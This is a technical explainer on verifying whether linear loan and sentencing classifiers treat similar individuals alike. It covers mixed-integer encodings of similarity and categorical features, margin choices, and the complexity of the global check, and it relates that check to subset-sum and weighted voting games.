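These bounds are linear and valid, but they can be very loose. With t = 14.5, loan scores range from −14.5 to 16.5, and the first relaxation gives a lower bound of −239.25, while the true minimum is −0.25. The solver then divides the range of a score into smaller intervals and computes tighter inequalities for each. *Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers* (2026) describes this procedure in Gurobi. It is called spatial branching because the solver splits continuous variables as well as integer ones.

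Another option is to linearise every product of features separately. This works if all features are 0 or 1. Saghand, Rigterink and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Multiplicative Programs by Binary-encoding the Multiplication Operation*, give the standard inequalities, which for a new variable u that stands for xᵢx′ⱼ are

u ≤ xᵢ, u ≤ x′ⱼ and u ≥ xᵢ + x′ⱼ − 1.

Together with u ≥ 0, these three inequalities force u to equal the product whenever both features are 0 or 1. The result is a MILP with n² extra variables and three inequalities for each. The loan score needs 16 extra variables and 48 inequalities, and a model with 100 features needs 10,000 extra variables and 30,000 inequalities. The extra variables do not improve the first bound in the loan example. If every feature of both applicants equals one half, all 16 can be zero, and the lower bound is again −239.25.

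Researchers are still trying to tighten such bounds, for example in *New reformulations for 0-1 quadratic programming problem using quadratic nonconvex reformulation techniques* (2026), which addresses problems with 0/1 variables. Performance also depends heavily on the solver. In a December 2025 benchmark of 97 non-convex quadratic problems with 0/1 variables, the best solver finished 94 per cent and SCIP 37 per cent (*Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*). Those were not verification problems, though.

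A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum of g(x)g(x′), so it has little reason to compute the exact value. The exact minimum is harder to find when the model has no violations. The scores of similar inputs then never have opposite signs, and finding the minimum can mean minimising a product of two positive numbers. Matsui (1995) proved in *NP-hardness of Linear Multiplicative Programming and Related Problems* that this is NP-hard in general, even when all variables are continuous. For pairs with opposite signs, the verifier maximises the product of the two positive numbers g(x) and −g(x′), which Saghand and colleagues note takes only polynomial time with continuous variables.

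A verifier can avoid the product by splitting the range of both scores at zero. Where both scores are at least zero, L is 0 and the first McCormick inequality gives p ≥ 0. Where both are at most zero, the second inequality gives the same bound. This leaves only the regions where one score is at least zero and the other is at most zero, which the verifier can describe directly with linear inequalities.

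### Two inequalities instead of a product

The linear encoding looks for a pair of valid, similar inputs with

g(x) ≥ 0 and g(x′) ≤ −τ.

The margin τ is a small positive number. Any solution is a violating pair, because the classifier accepts x and rejects x′. If the solver proves that no solution exists, then the rejected input in any violating pair must score above −τ.

This is a MILP with the same 2n variables as the problem for regressors and two more inequalities. It needs no variable for the class, since the encoding specifies which input has which class. If all the features are continuous, it is a linear program. John and colleagues state that the relaxed problem for linear models can be solved in polynomial time. For classifiers, this follows from the two inequalities, but not from the product that John and colleagues use.

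Because the similarity constraints are symmetric, the verifier does not have to repeat the search with g(x) negative and g(x′) positive. It may have to if similarity depends on the order of the two inputs. For example, a lender might call an income similar to x if it is within 10 per cent of x. An income of 90 is then similar to 100, but 100 is not similar to 90, because 10 per cent of 90 is only 9. The verifier must then solve both versions, unless the property concerns only one direction, such as "nobody outside group A should be refused when the same person inside it would be approved".

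A local query is even simpler because the class of the given input x is known, so only one inequality remains. If x is an approved applicant, the solver looks for a similar x′ with g(x′) ≤ −τ. Even the product would cause no convexity problem here, because g(x) is a constant and the objective is linear.

### Choosing the margin

A refusal means g(x′) < 0, but linear and integer solvers do not handle strict inequalities. A problem with a strict inequality may have no best solution, because there is no largest number below zero. Setting τ to zero would allow false alarms. For example, with t = 14, two identical home owners outside group A both score exactly zero, so they would satisfy both inequalities even though the lender approves both.

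If the weights, b and the features are whole numbers, every score is too, so a negative score is at most −1 and τ = 1 is exact. In the loan example with t = 15, the solver now finds the home owner with scores of 0 and −1. With t = 14, a violation would require the other features to add up to 13, which they cannot, so the solver proves that there is none. If the weights and b have two decimal places and the features are whole numbers, τ = 0.01 is also exact.

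In other cases, the encoding leaves out violations in which the refused input scores between −τ and 0, and these may be the only violations. Suppose membership of group A adds 0.3 points to the score, and income can move the score to any value near zero. Some applicants outside the group who score between −0.3 and 0 would get the loan if they belonged to it. But with τ = 0.5 the solver finds no violation, because the encoding requires the approved and refused scores to differ by at least 0.5. A useful τ must therefore be no larger than Δ, the largest score difference between similar inputs, and preferably much smaller. But if τ is too small, a violation becomes hard to distinguish from a rounding error.

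A verifier can keep τ out of the constraints by giving the solver an objective:

minimise g(x′)

subject to g(x) ≥ 0 and the similarity and validity constraints.

The minimum is negative exactly when the model has a violating pair. In the loan example it is −1 for t = 15 and 0 for t = 14, so this version distinguishes the two thresholds without any adjustment. If no valid input has a score of at least zero, the problem has no solution, and there is no violation because the classifier refuses everyone. A computed minimum of −0.000000001 could still be a real violation or a rounding error, but the user can see how close it is to zero. A plain "no violation" with a fixed τ would hide this.

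### Finding the clearest violation

Different objectives also find different violating pairs. Suppose that t = 15 and that similar applicants may differ in savings as well as group. Applicants with a job but no home can then have 10, 11, 16 or 17 points, and home owners without a job can have 14, 15, 20 or 21. Both sets include approvals and refusals. Applicants with neither a job nor a home always fall short of the threshold, and those with both always reach it. With τ = 1, the solver returns these pairs:

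| Objective | Approved score | Refused score |
|---|---|---|
| minimise g(x′) | 1 or 2 | −5 |
| maximise g(x) | 6 | −1 |
| maximise g(x) − g(x′) | 2 (or 6) | −5 (or −1) |
| maximise the smaller of g(x) and −g(x′) | 2 | −4 or −5 |

The third objective has two optimal answers, each with a gap of 7 points, and the solver may return either. In one of them, the refused applicant is only one point short. The fourth objective avoids such borderline cases by maximising the distance from zero of whichever score is closer to it. This objective is still linear. The verifier adds a variable m, requires g(x) ≥ m and g(x′) ≤ −m, and maximises m, whose maximum here is 2.

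That objective can miss a violation when m is 0 if the verifier checks only m. When only the group may differ, the violating pair has scores of 0 and −1, so m is 0, but m can also be 0 when there is no violation. The verifier must either keep the condition g(x′) ≤ −τ or lower the threshold to 14.5, which makes m equal to 0.5.

Some scores have more than one threshold. Pennsylvania's sentencing aid has thresholds at 5 and 12, and two similar offenders fall into different categories exactly when at least one threshold separates their totals. Because totals are whole numbers, the verifier can check for this by solving two MILPs. The first requires one offender's total to be at least 5 and a similar offender's to be at most 4, and the second uses 12 and 11 instead.

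## How are categorical features written as constraints?

Many features in credit and census data are categories, such as marital status or type of housing. A linear model can use them only after its developers convert them to numbers, and the verifier needs constraints that match this conversion. Suppose the lender replaces its question about home ownership with one about type of housing, and gives 0 points for renting, 4 for living with parents and 14 for owning a home.

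John and colleagues replaced each text category with an integer. In alphabetical order, owners would be 0, people living with parents 1 and renters 2. A linear model has only one weight for this code, so the points for people living with parents must be exactly halfway between those for owners and renters. The model therefore cannot give the three groups 0, 4 and 14 points, respectively.

The numbering also affects which applicants count as similar. With a tolerance of 1, someone living with parents is similar to an owner and to a renter, but owners and renters are not similar. The largest difference in housing points between similar applicants is then 10. If the codes were instead 0 for parents, 1 for renters and 2 for owners, owners and renters would be similar and the largest difference would be 14. With δ = 12, there is a violation under the second numbering but not under the first. John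 and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments because every tolerance was 0 or infinite.

### One-hot variables for a pair of applicants

A one-hot encoding imposes no order. Each applicant has three 0/1 variables: r for renting, p for living with parents and o for owning. Exactly one of them must equal 1, and the verifier has to require this of both applicants:

r + p + o = 1 and r′ + p′ + o′ = 1.

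Housing then adds 4p + 14o points to one score and 4p′ + 14o′ to the other. Further constraints specify which kinds of housing count as similar:

| Two applicants' housing is similar if | Constraints | Largest difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| it is the same | r = r′, p = p′, o = o′ | 0 |
| both own or neither does | o = o′ | 4 |
| they are not a renter and an owner | r + o′ ≤ 1, o + r′ ≤ 1 | 10 |
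| always | none | 14 |

The verifier can express any choice of similar levels in this way, because one inequality is enough to exclude one ordered pair of levels.

A numerical tolerance does not work for one-hot variables. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the variables can take fractional values, a tolerance of 0.3 lets (1, 0, 0) change to (0.7, 0.3, 0), which still mostly represents the original level, while a tolerance of 0.9 allows (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which represents no level. If the variables must be 0 or 1, a tolerance below 1 forces the levels to be equal, and a tolerance of 1 or more lets them differ freely.

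Some similarity rules limit how many features may differ. The verifier then needs a 0/1 variable c that equals 1 when the housing differs:

c ≥ r − r′, c ≥ p − p′ and c ≥ o − o′.

If a renter is compared with an owner, r − r′ is 1, so c must be 1. If both have the same housing, all three differences are zero and c can be 0. With one such variable per feature, "at most K features differ" means the variables sum to at most K. The weighted budget from the earlier example becomes 2c₁ + 3c₂ + 4c₃ ≤ 5, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the variables for savings, job and home. The solver may set c to 1 when nothing differs, but this only uses up budget. A rule that at least one feature must differ also needs the upper bounds c ≤ 2 − r − r′, c ≤ 2 − p − p′ and c ≤ 2 − o − o′.

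Counting the variables that change instead of the features would be a mistake, because every change of housing alters two of the three variables.

Statisticians often drop the variable for one level, called the reference level, because the three variables always add up to 1 and so duplicate the constant b. If renting is the reference level, only p and o remain, with p + o ≤ 1, and both are 0 for a renter. Dropping a level adds its weight to b and subtracts it from the other weights. For the region feature, dropping the first level changes the weights from 3, −2 and 5 to −5 and 2, and the largest difference between levels is still 7.

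The variable c now needs inequalities in both directions: c ≥ p − p′, c ≥ p′ − p, c ≥ o − o′, and c ≥ o′ − o. Without the reversed inequalities, the verifier would miss a change from renter to owner, where p − p′ is 0 and o − o′ is −1.

If the developers trained the model on integer codes, the verifier must use those codes to compute the score. But it can still use one-hot variables for the similarity constraints, with an equation that links the two:

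code = 0·o + 1·p + 2·r.

Guns, Bleukx and colleagues (2026), in *Translating finite-domain integer constraint models*, use equations of this kind in CPMpy, software that prepares problems for solvers. Encoding each statement of the form "p is 1 exactly when the code is 1" separately would take an extra variable and four inequalities with weak relaxations. In 250 optimisation problems from a 2024 solver competition, detecting categorical variables and linking them by equations reduced the number of constraints by 63 per cent on average. Gurobi solved the most problems when CPMpy combined this with other reformulations designed for integer solvers. These were general optimisation problems, so the gain for verification could differ.

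### Levels with a real order

Some categories do have an order, such as education or bands of income. An ordered encoding has one 0/1 variable for each threshold. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, use it for data from the credit-scoring company FICO, where three variables record whether the average age of a customer's accounts is at least 3, 5 and 7 years. Anyone who passes a higher threshold must also pass the lower ones, so

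y₇ ≤ y₅ ≤ y₃.

An average of six years gives y₃ = 1, y₅ = 1 and y₇ = 0. Only four of the eight possible combinations of values satisfy the nesting.

The sum y₃ + y₅ + y₇ is the level, from 0 to 3, so "at most one level apart" can be written as two linear inequalities on the difference between two customers' sums. Suppose the three thresholds are worth 2, 3 and 5 points. Two customers one level apart can differ by at most 5 points. If the verifier left out the nesting, it could compare a customer with only y₅ and y₇ equal to 1, who has 8 points, with a customer with only y₃ equal to 1, who has 2. It would report a difference of 6, although the first customer cannot exist.

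(A table of example constraints in the paper gets this wrong for degrees. It requires exactly one of the variables for "bachelor's" and "master's" to equal 1, and also requires the first to be at least as large as the second. Together, these conditions make everyone's highest degree a bachelor's.)

Guns and colleagues also describe a more compact encoding, which writes the level as a binary number. Four levels need four one-hot variables or three thresholds, but only two binary digits. The score may no longer be linear in these digits, though. In the example, the levels are worth 0, 2, 5 and 10 points, but two digits worth 2 and 5 points would give the top level 7 points instead of 10.

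### Rules that exclude impossible records

Feature values that are each valid on their own may be impossible in combination. The simplest rules that exclude such combinations are implications between 0/1 variables. "If a then b" becomes a ≤ b, and "a and b cannot both be true" becomes a + b ≤ 1. In Pennsylvania's sentencing aid, for example, an offender with no previous convictions cannot have a previous conviction for a property offence. Other rules allow at most K of a list of variables to equal 1. One-hot encodings with a dropped level are a special case with K = 1.

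The rule from consumer finance that hours ≤ 168 × employed is an implication that involves a number. Guns and colleagues give the general form. To impose an inequality such as w·x ≥ v only when a 0/1 variable z equals 1, the verifier writes

w·x + M(1 − z) ≥ v,

where M is large enough to make the inequality true for every input when z is 0. This is known as a big-M constraint.

M should be as small as possible. If M is 168 in the hours rule, the relaxation requires someone who works 40 hours to have a value of at least 40/168, or about 0.24, for "employed". If M is 10,000, a value of 0.004 is enough. Both choices allow the same real people, but the larger M gives a weaker relaxation, so the solver may have to branch more.

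A missing rule can produce a false violation. Suppose the lender also awards 0.1 points for each weekly working hour and approves loans at 9 points. Similar applicants may differ only in their group. Without the hours rule, the solver can return this pair:

| | Outside group A | In group A |
|---|---|---|
| savings | 6 | 6 |
| job | 0 | 0 |
| housing (renting) | 0 | 0 |
| 25 hours of work a week | 2.5 | 2.5 |
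| group | 0 | 1 |
| total | 8.5, refused | 9.5, approved |

Nobody without a job works 25 hours a week. For the group to change a decision, the other features must total at least 8 but less than 9. Once the verifier adds the rule, applicants without a job can get only 0, 4, 6, 10, 14 or 20 points from those features, and applicants with a job always get at least 10, so the violation disappears. The solver then proves that there are no others.

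John and colleagues mention that users can add linear constraints based on their knowledge of the domain, but report no experiments with such constraints. Such rules are worth checking against real records first. If the lender's forms record current employment but working hours over the past year, some real applicants break the hours rule, and the proof would not cover them.

### Numbers mixed with special codes

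Some numeric features use codes for people who have no ordinary value. In FICO's data, the number of months since a customer's last missed payment is recorded as −7 if there was none, −8 if there are no usable accounts and −9 if there is no credit record. If a model treats these codes as ordinary numbers and gives points for each month, a customer who has never missed a payment scores lower than one who missed one this month.

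Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, gives constraints for such features, which he calls the mixed polytope. They use a 0/1 variable for each code, another variable n that equals 1 when the feature is a real number, and a variable m for the number itself. If m ranges from 0 to 120 months and is set to 0 for customers with a code, the constraints are

d₇ + d₈ + d₉ + n = 1 and 0 ≤ m ≤ 120n.

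The second has the same form as the hours rule. Each code can have its own weight, so the model can give a better score to customers who have never missed a payment.

Russell also allows m to take some other value F for customers with a code, such as the median. If real numbers range from L to U, then

m = F − a + u, with 0 ≤ a ≤ (F − L)n and 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F)n.

(The paper prints L − F instead of F − L, which would rule out all real numbers whenever F is greater than L.)

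Russell aimed to explain individual decisions, where only one record is unknown. Verifying a pair requires a separate copy of these constraints for each input. With a tolerance of three months, the inequality |m − m′| ≤ 3 alone would count a customer who missed a payment two months ago as similar to one who has never missed one, for whom m′ is 0. The verifier must also set d₇ = d₇′, d₈ = d₈′ and d₉ = d₉′, so that both customers have the same code or both have an actual number of months.

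This encoding turns the 23 features in FICO's data into 56. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) also recommends it for missing values, especially when the dataset records why a value is missing.

### Similarity as a logical formula

Ruoss and colleagues let a regulator define similarity with a logical formula, built from linear comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". For example, two people can count as similar if all their categorical features except race are equal and their numerical features each differ by at most α. Their software translates the formula into a MILP for one given person x, so only the similar person x′ is unknown.

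If x is a renter and housing must stay the same, the constraints are r′ = 1 and p′ = o′ = 0. If housing may change, the only constraint is r′ + p′ + o′ = 1. A numeric feature must satisfy x − α ≤ x′ ≤ x + α. A global query also needs variables for x, so "housing must stay the same" becomes the three equations in the first row of the housing table.

"And" simply means imposing both sets of constraints. "Or" is harder, because the verifier must impose at least one set without knowing which. One of Ruoss and colleagues' rules for census data says that two people under 37 are similar if their ages differ by less than 2.63 years, and that two people over 37 are similar if their ages differ by less than 5.26 years. In whole years, the limits are 2 and 5. The verifier adds a 0/1 variable for each case, v for the younger and z for the older, and requires v + z ≥ 1. If ages range from 18 to 80, the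 constraints for the younger case are

age ≤ 36 + 44(1 − v) and age′ ≤ 36 + 44(1 − v),

|age − age′| ≤ 2 + 60(1 − v).

When v is 1, both people must be under 37 and at most two years apart. When v is 0, the constraints allow any ages. The older case works the same way with z. Two people aged 36 and 38 satisfy neither case, so a proof under this rule does not cover them.

Ruoss and colleagues require v to equal 1 exactly when its case holds. The formulation here only requires the case to hold when v = 1, which is sufficient and takes fewer constraints. At least one of v and z must be 1, so any pair the solver finds is similar, and for any similar pair the solver can choose values of v and z that satisfy the constraints.

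Their translation handles "not" by moving it inwards until it applies only to single comparisons. "Not (a or b)" becomes "not a and not b", and "not (income ≤ 30)" becomes "income > 30". They say that a MILP can encode strict inequalities like this one directly, but solvers do not accept them. For a whole-number feature, the verifier can write income ≥ 31 instead. For a continuous feature, it needs a small margin, like the τ for refused scores, which makes the encoding slightly inexact.

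### One solver run for each combination

A verifier can also avoid integer variables by solving a separate problem for each combination of discrete values. John and colleagues' algorithm does this for the discrete features the user selects. If the user selects them all, only continuous variables remain. Each problem is then an ordinary linear program for regressors and for classifiers with the two-inequality encoding.

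This works well for a few features. Housing needs three runs if it must be the same for both applicants and nine if it may differ. But the numbers multiply with each further feature:

| Three-level features | Runs if all must agree | Runs if all may differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |

Russell describes an earlier explanation method that treated race, a 0/1 feature, as a number and suggested values such as −0.7. Its developers fixed this by running the search twice, once for each value, and keeping the better result. Russell estimates that the same approach would take about four million runs on FICO's data.

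Validity rules reduce the number of possible feature patterns, but often leave too many to enumerate. Pennsylvania's sentencing aid has 37 0/1 features in Lawless and colleagues' encoding, which gives 137 billion patterns. Requiring exactly one age band, one gender and one band for the number of previous convictions still leaves about a billion patterns for a single offender.

Branch and bound splits on the same features, but only when the relaxation does not settle the answer, and one bound can rule out millions of combinations at once. Listing combinations is therefore most useful for a handful of protected attributes, where the runs are few and can be done in parallel. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with random samples of valid records when the list would be too long. Sampling works for any model, but it supports only probabilistic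 claims.

### What fractional levels do to the answer

John and colleagues' algorithm can also let the discrete features not on the list take fractional values. As with fractional ages, a "no violation" answer is still valid, but a violating pair may contain values that no actual input could have.

In the loan score without points for hours, with a threshold of 10, group membership changes a decision only if the other features add up to 9. Their possible totals are 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16, 20, 24 and 30, so the model has no violation. But if housing can be fractional, an applicant can be half an owner and half living with parents, which is worth 7 + 2 = 9 points. The solver then reports a violation because this applicant is refused outside group A and approved inside it.

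Fractional housing can be worth anything from 0 to 14 points, so with savings and a job the total can be anything from 0 to 30. The relaxed search therefore finds a "violation" at every whole-number threshold from 1 to 31, although most are not real. It can still prove there is no violation if the group's weight is 0.

For a regressor, allowing fractional housing values would not change the result here. The largest difference in housing points is 14 with or without them, because a mixture of levels cannot be worth more than the best level or less than the worst. Russell makes the same point about the mixed polytope. With a linear objective alone, the optimum is a valid record, but adding a condition on the score can make it fractional.

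A verifier can therefore start by allowing fractional levels and accept any proof of "no violation". If it instead finds a pair with fractional levels, it can restore the whole-number requirement for the features that came out fractional and search again. Because there are finitely many features, this procedure ends with a real pair or a proof, provided that each search runs to completion.

Lawless and colleagues combine fractional levels with a short list of combinations to check whether people can obtain a different decision by changing their features. Their version of FICO's data has 42 binary features, which give more than four trillion combinations. They list only the four combinations of two of these features and let the other 40 take fractional values, because they prove that this cannot change the answer under the remaining rules.

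## How hard is the exact problem in theory?

If each feature has its own tolerance, simple arithmetic gives the largest difference between a linear regressor's predictions for two similar inputs. A linear classifier can be hard to verify even when similar inputs are allowed to differ only in protected attributes, because the answer depends on exactly which totals the other features can produce just below the threshold.

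### The window below the threshold

Suppose that only protected attributes may differ, and that all their values are possible whatever the other features are. The unprotected features contribute the same total, r, to both scores. The protected attributes contribute at most M and at least m. The classifier has a violating pair exactly when some valid input has

−b − M ≤ r < −b − m.

If r lies in this window, then r + M + b ≥ 0 and r + m + b < 0, so the most favourable protected values lead to an approval and the least favourable to a refusal. Conversely, suppose that a protected contribution of c leads to an approval and one of c′ to a refusal. Then r ≥ −b − c ≥ −b − M and r < −b − c′ ≤ −b − m, so r lies in the window.

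The width of the window, M − m, is the largest score difference Δ between similar inputs. The window's position depends on b. The verifier now has to find only one set of unprotected values instead of a pair of inputs.

In the loan example, b is −t, M is 1 and m is 0, so the window runs from t − 1 up to but not including t, or from 17 up to but not including 18 when the threshold is 18. The unprotected features can add up to 0, 6, 10, 14, 16, 20, 24 or 30 points, and none of these totals is in the window. The classifier is therefore fair in this sense, even though group membership has a nonzero weight.

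The relaxation cannot prove that there is no violation at 18, because it allows fractions. A job and half a home are worth 10 + 7 = 17 points, which means a refusal outside group A and an approval inside it. The solver therefore has to branch on whether the applicant has a home. Without a home, an applicant has at most 16 points, which is too few. With a home, the applicant needs exactly 3 more points, and a fraction of the savings or the job can still supply them, so the solver has to branch on those too. In total, it examines seven regions to rule out eight combinations.

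A continuous feature can make the problem easier. Suppose income adds anything from 0 to R points. The total from the discrete features then only has to fall between −b − M − R and −b − m, a window wider by R, because income can make up the rest. With a threshold of 18 and R = 0.5, the wider window starts at 16.5 and still contains no possible total. With R = 1, it starts at 16, and an applicant with savings, a job and the full point for income is a violation.

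A window at least as wide as the largest gap between neighbouring totals cannot fit between two of them, so the verifier only has to check that the smallest total is below the top of the window and the largest is at or above the bottom. The largest gap in the loan example is 6, so R = 5 is enough. The largest gap can be hard to find, but with 0/1 features it is never more than the largest absolute weight, because the verifier can go from the lowest total to the highest by changing one feature at a time, and no step is larger than that. A classifier is therefore easy to verify if its continuous features together can move the score by at least as much as any single 0/1 feature.

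### Why the global question is hard

With 0/1 features alone, the loan question at a threshold of 18 is whether some of the numbers 6, 10 and 14 add up to 17. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves them all in polynomial time. coNP is the class where every "no" has such a proof. "Is this classifier free of violations?" belongs to coNP because a violating pair proves that the answer is "no".

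In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study whether a set of features determines a classifier's answer, so that changing the other features never changes it. They prove in Proposition 6 that, for linear classifiers with 0/1 features, which they call perceptrons, checking this for one given input (the local version) takes polynomial time, while checking it for every input (the global version) is coNP-complete.

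The global version is the fairness question when the set consists of all the unprotected features. These features determine every answer exactly when the classifier never assigns different classes to two inputs that agree on them. Bassan and colleagues point out the connection, comparing features that never affect the answer to protected features such as gender.

The local check takes one pass through the features. For an applicant with a job and a home, the fixed features contribute 24 points and the group adds 0 or 1. The lowest and highest possible totals are 24 and 25, both above the approval threshold of 18. For the global check, the verifier would have to repeat this calculation for every combination of the fixed features, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations.

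That alone does not prove the problem hard, since there might be a shortcut. To show that a general shortcut is unlikely, Bassan and colleagues turn any subset-sum problem into a classifier. Given positive whole numbers z₁, …, zₙ and a target T, they use the numbers as weights, add one more feature with a weight of ½, and set b = −(T + ¼). The extra feature plays the part of the protected attribute. If the chosen numbers add up to s, the two scores are

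s − T − ¼ without the extra feature, and s − T + ¼ with it.

If s equals T, the scores are −¼ and ¼, so the extra feature changes the class. If s is at least T + 1, both scores are positive, and if s is at most T − 1, both are negative. The classifier therefore has a violating pair exactly when some of the numbers add up to T. A fast verifier for all linear classifiers would solve every subset-sum problem quickly too. (In this paper a score of zero counts as negative, but that does not matter here because no score is zero.)

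The result also implies that some fair classifiers have no short proof of fairness in any format, unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt. However, a violation always has a short proof, because anyone can check it by computing two scores.

Bassan and colleagues show that the global check is coNP-complete for neural networks, as it is for linear classifiers, but takes only polynomial time for decision trees. By this measure, linear classifiers are not simple models. For a tree, the verifier compares every pair of leaves that give different answers, and finds a violation if the paths to the two leaves do not contradict each other on any unprotected feature. However, a tree that makes the same decisions as a linear classifier can be far larger.

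Some questions about a single applicant are also hard. Suppose the threshold is 15 and an applicant in group A has a job and a home. Leaving the group would not change the decision, because the job and home are worth 24 points. But the home and group membership together also guarantee approval, with exactly 15 points, and neither does so alone. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a given applicant, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a feature belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the decision.

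### Voters without power

Game theorists studied the same problem long before anyone applied it to fairness. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) defines a dummy as a player who contributes nothing to any coalition, meaning the player's votes never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If the loan features are players and the threshold is the quota, group membership is a dummy exactly when it never changes a decision.

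Players in these games cannot have negative votes, but features can have negative weights. Reversing the feature solves this, because losing 4 points for having a debt is the same as gaining 4 for having none and lowering b by 4.

Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the player with the fewest votes can ever change the outcome. They start from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a player with that many votes, an extra player gets one vote, and the quota is one more than half the sum of the list. The extra player can change the outcome only if some coalition of the others has exactly half that sum. They also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether replacing one player with another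 who has a different number of votes can ever change the outcome. This corresponds to deciding whether a classifier's decision can ever change when a one-hot protected attribute switches between two levels with different weights.

One of their examples shows that a weight's size can be a poor guide to its influence. Four players have 10 votes each, a fifth has 1, and the quota is 21. Any three players win and any two lose, so the player with 1 vote has as much power as the others. If the quota were 22, that player would have no power. A small weight on a protected attribute can therefore have as much influence as any other weight in the model, or none.

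The difficulty comes partly from the way a game is written down. Aziz (2008), in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*, shows that dummies are easy to find from a list of all minimal winning coalitions, which are the winning coalitions that would lose if any member left. A player is a dummy exactly when it is in none of them. With a threshold of 18, the loan score has two minimal winning coalitions, savings with home and job with home. The group is in neither, so it is a dummy. But the list can be very long. Matsui and Matsui treat the US Electoral College as a game with 51 players, using 1990s vote counts, and find more than 51 trillion minimal winning coalitions, even though the weights and quota fit on a few lines.

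### A fast method for small whole numbers

If the weights are small positive whole numbers, the verifier can compute every total that the unprotected features can reach. It starts with 0 and adds one feature at a time. In the loan example with a threshold of 18:

- savings gives 0 and 6;
- job adds 10 and 16;
- home adds 14, as well as 20, 24 and 30, which are too high to matter.

The number 17 is not on the list, so there is no violation. This method is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones. It is fast because all combinations with the same total share one entry, so the table has at most t entries. With n features, the verifier needs about n × t steps instead of 2ⁿ. A one-hot feature needs at most one pass through the table per level.

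Matsui and Matsui use such a table to find all the dummies at once. They order the players from most votes to fewest and, for each player, find the largest losing total that the players before it can reach. If adding the votes of this player and everyone after it still does not reach the quota, then this player and everyone after it are dummies. In the loan example, the largest losing total for group membership is 16, and adding its 1 vote gives 17, which is below the quota of 18, so group membership is a dummy.

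For the Electoral College, with a quota of 270, this takes about 14,000 steps, while the players other than a given state can form more than a quadrillion coalitions. A related program calculated the power of every state in a few minutes on a 1990s workstation. Even the smallest states, with three votes each, change the result for 2.3 per cent of the coalitions of the others, so none of them is a dummy.

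The table can also hold the number of combinations that give each total. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, obtain these counts from the product of the terms 1 + x^w, with one term for each player's votes w. When the product is multiplied out, the coefficient of xʲ is the number of coalitions with j votes. A player with w votes makes the difference for coalitions of the others that have between q − w and q − 1 votes, where q is the quota. This is the same window as before. For the loan score with a threshold of 18, the counts are:

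| Feature | Points | Window | Totals of the other features in the window | Combinations affected, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| group A | 1 | 17 | none | 0 |
| savings | 6 | 12 to 17 | 14, 15 | 2 |
| job | 10 | 8 to 17 | 14, 15 | 2 |
| home | 14 | 4 to 17 | 6, 7, 10, 11, 16, 17 | 6 |

Savings and a job matter equally often, although a job is worth 4 points more. The counts treat every combination as equally common, but some are more common than others among real applicants. Kakimura and Terai's algorithm finds the counts for all players in about n + q log q steps, if each arithmetic operation counts as one step.

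This is consistent with the hardness results. Aziz and colleagues explain that those results apply to weights written in binary, where a number with few digits can be very large. Each extra decimal digit in the weights makes the table ten times longer. For a fitted model with 100 features and totals of up to 50 points, a table for weights with three decimal places has about 50,000 entries and takes about 5 million steps to fill. With twelve decimal places, it would take about 5 quadrillion steps.

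Rounding the weights can help if the verifier allows for the error. With 100 features, rounding each weight to three decimal places changes a total by at most 0.05. If no rounded total lies in the window or within 0.05 of it, the original model has no violation. If one does, the original model may or may not have a violation.

Another method does not depend on the number of digits. With 40 features, for example, the verifier splits them into two groups of 20, lists the roughly one million totals of each group and sorts one list. For each total in the other list, it searches the sorted list for a total that brings the sum into the window. The work grows roughly as 2^(n/2) for n features, so 40 features are manageable and 100 are not. Kakimura and Terai cite an enumeration method for voting games with a similar growth rate.

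Branch and bound can be slow even where the table is fast. Suppose 101 features are worth 2 points each, the group is worth 1 and the threshold is 102. A violation needs an unprotected total of 101, which is impossible because all totals are even. But the relaxation can reach 101 with fractional features, even after the solver has fixed any 50 features to 0 or 1. Plain branch and bound would therefore have to create more than a quadrillion regions, while the table needs about 10,000 steps. A solver that first divides the equation by 2 can immediately rule out a violation, because 0/1 variables cannot sum to 50.5. This simplification may not work for models with less obvious patterns.

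Violations are often easy to find when there are many features. Twenty 0/1 features have about a million combinations. If their totals range over 100 points, a window one point wide contains about 10,000 combinations on average, though fewer near the ends of the range. A model like this usually has a violation unless something prevents it, such as a protected weight of zero, a threshold out of reach, a regular pattern in the weights, or rules that exclude most combinations. The hardest cases tend to have a window so narrow that the expected number of combinations in it is around one.

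### Questions with a single score inequality

Some global questions are easy because they involve only one condition on the score. One example is whether anyone without a home can get the loan when the threshold is 18. The verifier sets home to 0 and gives the applicant every other point. The total is 1 + 6 + 10 = 17, so nobody without a home can get the loan.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions that every input in a class must meet. They prove that checking such a condition for a linear classifier with 0/1 features takes only logarithmic memory, and therefore polynomial time. A condition may have several parts, such as "owns a home" and "has either savings or a job, but not both". For each part, the verifier builds the negation into the classifier and searches for an input that still gets the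 class. An input violates the second part when its savings and job features are equal, so one variable can replace both and the score remains linear.

Calautti and colleagues suggest using these conditions to uncover bias, for example when only men can get a loan. But this detects only the most extreme cases. With a threshold of 17, applicants don't have to be in group A to get a loan, because home owners with savings get one regardless of group. Group membership still decides the outcome for applicants with savings and a job but no home.

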